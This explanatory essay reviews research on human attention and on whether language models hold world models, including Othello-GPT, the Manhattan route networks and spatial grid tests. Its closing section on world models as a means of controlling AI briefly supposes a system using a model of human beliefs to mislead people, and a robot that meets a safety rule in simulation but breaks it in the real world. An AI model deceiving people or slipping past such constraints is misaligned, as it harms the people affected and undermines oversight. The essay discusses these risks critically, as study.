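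Belledonne and colleagues report that the model captures how effortful tracking feels to people as well as how accurate they are. Two trials can end with all the targets correctly identified even though one took far more work. None of the rules in the table can capture this difference without some further measure of work. In *The nature and computation of attentional effort*, Belledonne, Yildirim and Scholl (2024) propose that felt effort follows a peak/end rule rather than a simple sum, so the hardest moment and the final moments count most.

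Earlier models explained part of this. Vul, Frank and colleagues (2009) showed that an ideal observer would also make many of the tracking errors people make, because the objects' positions are uncertain. Those errors therefore need not come from a special tracking system in the mind. Srivastava and Vul's *Attention dynamics in multiple object tracking* (2015) allocates attention by confusability, giving finer spatial resolution to targets that are easy to mistake for something else. Adaptive computation produces much the same behavior without a rule about confusability. It gives a confusable target more processing because that processing is likely to affect the answer. The same principle could in theory apply to driving or cooking, where confusability may be irrelevant, but the 2026 paper tests only tracking.

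### The debate over what attention is

Researchers use the word "attention" for many different things. In a 2025 symposium, *New Perspectives in Computational Modeling of Human Attention*, Yildirim and Belledonne called attention "an outright confusing area to work in" and pointed to three papers from 2024 alone that belong to largely separate debates about it.

One of those papers was Rosenholtz's *Visual Attention in Crisis* (2024). Early theories held that people have to attend to objects one at a time even to combine a color with a shape. But people can take in the gist of a scene or a set of faces at a glance, which those theories would rule out. Researchers responded by adding attention that spreads over a whole scene, or a separate pathway that doesn't require selection, steadily complicating the theory. Rosenholtz argues that some supposed effects of attention come from the limits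 of peripheral vision. As a possible replacement for the theory, Rosenholtz suggests that all perception results from performing tasks of limited complexity.

In *A new algorithm of human attention*, Belledonne and Yildirim (2025) propose that perception draws on one general resource, perceptual computation, and rations it by one rule. They offer this account, adaptive computation, as an alternative both to defining perception by its tasks and to having separate mechanisms for separate contexts. They agree with Rosenholtz that goals shape perception throughout, but disagree about what is limited. Rosenholtz places the limit on the complexity of the task, so an overloaded person would have to do a simpler one. Belledonne and Yildirim place it on the amount of processing, so the person could keep the same task and neglect the objects that matter least to it.

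Rosenholtz's point about peripheral vision also applies to the flashed dots. People see small things best where they are looking, and they may well look toward the targets that need the most work. Separating the two explanations requires recording people's eye movements.

Other models at the symposium explain different parts of attention. Butkus, Ying and Kriegeskorte trained networks to find a handwritten digit among letters while keeping total activity low, which stood in for the energy that vision uses. Networks with attention reached the same accuracy with less activity than a network without it, and better predicted people's errors and difficulty ratings. Ahn and Zelinsky proposed that people searching for an object look where they can most easily imagine it. They measured this by how much a network would have to change the image to make the object appear there. Their model located about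 90 percent of targets and matched people's eye movements well, especially when the target was absent. Both models concern search in still images, so neither is a direct alternative to adaptive computation as an explanation of tracking.

The theory has more difficulty explaining how people miss things they are not looking for. In a well-known experiment, many viewers who were counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. A rule that ranks objects by relevance needs some estimate of an object before ranking it, and these viewers seem not to have registered the gorilla. In *The gorilla in the machine*, Belledonne and Yildirim (2026) have begun to model this blindness with a new hypothesis they call perceptual reframing.

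## What language models know, and whether world models would make AI safer

Yildirim's model of objects under cloth can simulate a falling sheet because the researchers gave it a physics engine. An LLM starts without one and learns mostly from text, yet it can answer many questions about how objects behave. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked in what sense an LLM knows the answers, and whether it has anything like the causal, structure-preserving world models that Yildirim attributes to people. They also argued that building world models into AI would make it safer. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the article in 2024.

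### Two kinds of knowledge

It is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. Yildirim and Paul think people know this by using a world model of how objects move and respond to forces, and they call this kind of knowledge worldly knowledge. A person has worldly knowledge of a statement only if the statement is about things or processes in the world and the person uses a world model to grasp them.

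Instrumental knowledge is knowledge that a system has through its ability to perform tasks across many domains. An LLM qualifies if its answers to a wide range of prompts are often relevant and approximately true. Yildirim and Paul suggest that this ability comes from the many tasks hidden in ordinary text. A paragraph that opens with "In summary" usually condenses what came before, so a network that has picked up on this will predict the paragraph's words better. On their account, the network estimates something like

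Pr(next word | input, language rules and patterns, task)

None of this requires much knowledge of the world. A translation system can turn Turkish into English by learning how words and phrases in the two languages correspond, without representing the things they refer to. But such abilities do go beyond grammar and word patterns, which some other researchers see as the limit for LLMs. Yildirim and Paul point out that an LLM can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to the network.

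They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it was easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer every time. When they used the words "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere was easier. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, given the text it had learned from, which works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. Two questions to one model, now an old one, can't establish this. Still, swapping in synonyms is a good test, because someone picturing the objects would give the same answer both times.

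### How predicting words could recover a world model

Yildirim and Paul suggest that LLMs might learn about the world through compression. An LLM has too few adjustable weights to memorize its training text, so it has to find regularities that summarize the text. Suppose a long table lists how many seconds objects took to fall from various heights. If air resistance is negligible, the table can be replaced by the formula t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula also gives the right time for heights that aren't listed. A world model is compact in the same way, and it would help predict text because much of what people write is about the world.

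However, text also reflects grammar and habits of phrasing, and many ways of compressing it capture only part of what produced it. Yildirim and Paul concede that believing LLMs recover world models takes "a leap of faith". They therefore turned to small artificial domains, where researchers know exactly what there is to recover.

The main example is Othello, a game in which players flip each other's pieces by surrounding them on an 8 × 8 board. Li and colleagues generated random legal games and trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They gave the network no information about the board. After training on 20 million games, it almost always predicted legal moves, according to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a review of the evidence by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

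To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity and output what is on a given square. Simple linear probes did poorly, while more powerful ones were about 98 percent accurate. But a powerful probe might work out the board from a compressed record of the moves. Neel Nanda then relabeled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and linear probes reached 99.5 percent accuracy. When researchers altered the activity that encoded the board, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so the network does use this information.

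Yildirim and Paul took this as evidence that next-token prediction can recover a world model, but they had three caveats. Othello-GPT was trained on an enormous number of games from a very small world, and the internet may not cover the real world nearly as densely. Each square on the board also had its own token, but most of what people write about has no such fixed list of parts. Finally, the recovered model might take a lot of computation to run.

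The evidence from LLMs trained on ordinary language was weaker. Abdou and colleagues compared how similar pairs of colors were inside language models with how similar they look to people. The correlation was roughly 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variance. Patel and Pavlick gave larger models, including GPT-3, a few examples from a single hue, and the models generalized to the rest of the color space better than chance. Yildirim and Paul expected better models to match human color perception more closely. But they thought the weak result mattered because colors fit into a three-dimensional space and people presumably write about them a great deal, whereas the physics of everyday objects is far more complicated.

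### Rules of thumb and impossible streets

Later work on Othello-GPT made the result harder to interpret. In 2024 students in a training program that Nanda had created reported that the network tracks the board with a large collection of small rules. One artificial neuron, for example, becomes active if a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some of the rules contradict one another, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell points out that they couldn't easily be adapted to a 10 × 10 board. Yildirim and Paul's definition requires a world model to be efficient, so such a large set of rules may not qualify even when it gives the correct state of every square.

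Whether LLMs have world models depends largely on what a world model must be able to do. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, which runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the moving planets) to a simulator that can predict what would happen if the sun were heavier. Mitchell sees some evidence for maps and orreries in LLMs but not much for detailed simulators, which are closest to what Yildirim means by a world model of physical objects.

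Accurate prediction is also weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a variant of Connect 4. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99 percent of positions.

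Their own tests look further ahead. Let q(s) be the true state of the world after a sequence of moves s, and C(s) the set of continuations that the model allows. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both:

q(s₁) = q(s₂) ⇒ C(s₁) = C(s₂)

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips across Manhattan. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the test above, because it usually allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. When the researchers forced random detours at 1 percent of turns, its share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 percent, and at 10 percent of turns it fell to 8 percent. A network trained on random wandering handled those detours almost perfectly but still scored only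 0.50 on the test. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions.

LLMs showed the same weakness. GPT-4 solved all of a set of seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. The best of the eight LLMs scored 0.53 on the same measure.

### How much of the world is worth modeling?

World models take a lot of computation to run, and for most purposes a rough one is enough. Yildirim and Paul therefore propose that the amount of worldly knowledge in an LLM depends on a trade-off between the computation a world model needs and the demands of the tasks that were common in training. They call this resource-rational, which means making the best use of limited computation by weighing the benefit of more processing against the resources it uses. If they are right, LLMs will do well where a coarse simulation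 would be enough and worse where the answer depends on fine detail.

The Manhattan networks fit this idea quite well. Someone who only drives the shortest route has little need to know the other streets, while random wandering requires a fuller map. The network trained on random routes was also larger and had more data than the one trained on shortest routes, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the routes. But a third network of the larger size, trained on ten times as many routes that were only roughly the shortest, was also nearly useless once detours were common. The kind of route used in training seems to matter more than the size of the network.

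The ball-and-box example fits the proposal less well. Balancing a sphere on a cube takes no finer simulation than balancing a ball on a box, so GPT-4's mistake suggests that it simulated neither. The proposal is also hard to test in LLMs, where any such trade-off is implicit, as Yildirim and Paul acknowledge. Researchers would need a separate measure of how detailed a simulation each question requires.

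### Finding the way around a grid

Yildirim also helped to test LLMs on a simpler kind of world, a set of connected places. In a typical question from Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, someone starts at a box turtle, moves right to a table lamp, up to a black bear, left to a hand plane and then down. The correct answer is the box turtle, because the route has closed a loop. The researchers assigned the objects at random, so a model couldn't rely on a map it had already seen. The main comparison used eight moves on each of four layouts:

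| Layout | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Ring | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Triangular grid | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The human scores come from the 18 people who remained after the researchers excluded five for failing attention checks, and each score is based on fewer than 50 answers. People found the unfamiliar grids difficult too. Across 6,100 of GPT-4's answers, each additional move multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.71, while the number of connections in the layout had no significant effect.

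GPT-4's mistakes are more informative than its scores. On hexagons, it did worse than the one in eight expected from guessing among the objects on the route, often because it gave the first object on the route. On square grids, its wrong answers tended to be close to the right location. Even when the prompt listed a 3 × 3 grid row by row, GPT-4 often confused objects in the same column, which were three or six places apart in the text. This suggests that it had represented the grid in two dimensions.

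The models were prompted to answer without any explanation, which kept them from working through the route in writing. Reasoning made a large difference on a related task in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, where Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) asked models to match photographs with captions that differed only in the arrangement of objects, such as a chair to the left of a table or a table to the left of a chair. Models that answered immediately performed at chance, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, were nearly perfect.

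*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used written descriptions of simulated homes, which makes its test more like the grids. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 percent of simple questions about objects, but only about 23 percent of questions that involved changing viewpoint or converting directions. These harder questions are close to Yildirim's test for structure, in which turning the representation has to give the same result as turning the room. In each of eight languages, every model that handled the simple questions scored less than half as high on the harder ones.

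In a small pilot, though, people given the same descriptions got none of the viewpoint questions right. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory when a scene is described only in text. If people can fail this test despite having world models of rooms, failing it is poor evidence that an LLM lacks one. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its score on these questions by 32 percentage points. Pan and colleagues left models trained for long reasoning to future work and did not include the strongest models of 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what those models can do.

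Written reasoning also makes it less clear where a world model has to be. Yamada and colleagues briefly tried step-by-step prompts on GPT-3.5, with examples that wrote each move as coordinates, such as (1,1) to (2,1), and accuracy improved. A list of coordinates preserves the structure of a grid, so an LLM that writes one has something like an explicit world model in its text rather than in the network's activity.

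### Is it knowledge at all?

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply in the same journal, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that an LLM is a tool, like a map, which doesn't know the way home although the person reading it may. They think that the people who build and use an LLM know things but the LLM does not, and that its answers are true and relevant only by human standards.

No test result could answer this objection. It has less force against instrumental knowledge, which Yildirim and Paul define by what a system can do, so the dispute there is partly about how to use the word "knowledge". The objection is stronger against worldly knowledge, because that requires a subject that uses a world model. The probes found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT and showed that it affects the moves, but that doesn't settle whether the network uses the representation as a person would.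 Mitchell notes that we don't know what uses the world model in a brain either.

Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction can lead to an understanding of causes. Someone who repeatedly sees colored lights on a wall change from green to yellow to red can predict the next color without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them. Psychologists usually use "instrumental" for what animals and people learn from the effects of their own actions, the kind of learning Goddu and colleagues think LLMs lack. In their journal abstract, Yildirim and Paul (2024) do little to clarify their use of the term, describing instrumental knowledge as gained "by using next-word generation as an instrument".

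The traffic light example shows that prediction can succeed without causal knowledge, but not that learning to predict can never produce it. The lights repeat one short pattern, whereas text contains many reports of what people did and what happened as a result. Developers also train LLMs with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the system's own outputs, so LLMs don't learn only from observation.

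### World models as a way to control AI

In 2021, Yildirim had linked his models to safer AI, and his article with Paul explains how that link might work. Engineers can't easily tell why an LLM gave a particular answer, and they have no direct way to program its behavior. LLMs also make things up, and Yildirim and Paul worry that an AI system's values could change unexpectedly. A world model represents things in a form people can interpret, so an engineer or user could state values and safety limits as explicit constraints on it.

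Suppose, to invent an example, that a household robot is carrying a kettle of boiling water past a child. If it tries out each plan in a world model that represents both, an engineer could require that

distance(kettle, child) ≥ 1 meter at every simulated moment

and the robot would reject any plan that broke the rule. Yildirim and Paul suggest pairing LLMs with world models, combining neural networks with symbolic rules, or designing neural networks that people can program directly.

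They write that world models "can readily enable truthfulness", which seems too strong. A world model can help a system avoid honest mistakes, but lying also requires knowledge of the truth, and a system with a good model of what people believe would be better at misleading them. A world model also doesn't determine a system's goals, so the simulator used to find a safe path for the kettle could also be used to find a dangerous one.

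The constraint also covers only what the model represents, and consent and fairness are harder to express as a formula than distance is. In a system that pairs an LLM with a world model, the LLM might leave the child out when it translates the scene, and the robot would then satisfy the constraint in simulation but violate it in the kitchen. Accurate world models are also hard to build, and in the cloth study the researchers supplied the correct physical settings. Errors matter more when a system searches for the best plan, because the highest-scoring plans are often those whose safety or value the model overestimates.

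The argument that explicit world models would make AI easier to inspect is stronger than the argument that they would make it easier to control. After an accident, engineers could check whether the robot had detected the child, which would tell them whether to fix its perception or its rules. This kind of access is also possible without an explicit world model, since researchers found and edited a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, an ordinary neural network. But they had to know what to look for, whereas an explicit model's variables would already be labeled.

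Yildirim and Paul also want future systems to fit their world models to the task, as people do. They cite work by Ho and colleagues in which people planning a route through a maze represent only some of the walls. This saves computation, but safety often depends on things that are irrelevant to the goal. A child across the kitchen doesn't matter to the task of boiling water until the child starts running. Designers would have to make safety part of the goal before the system simplifies its world model.

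The same difficulty applies to Yildirim's 2025 suggestion that goal-directed attention could help AI act safely. A robot with limited computing power could use adaptive computation, his model of such attention, to respond quickly to hazards that its goals take into account. Adaptive computation would help less with other hazards, just as some viewers missed the gorilla while paying close attention to their task.
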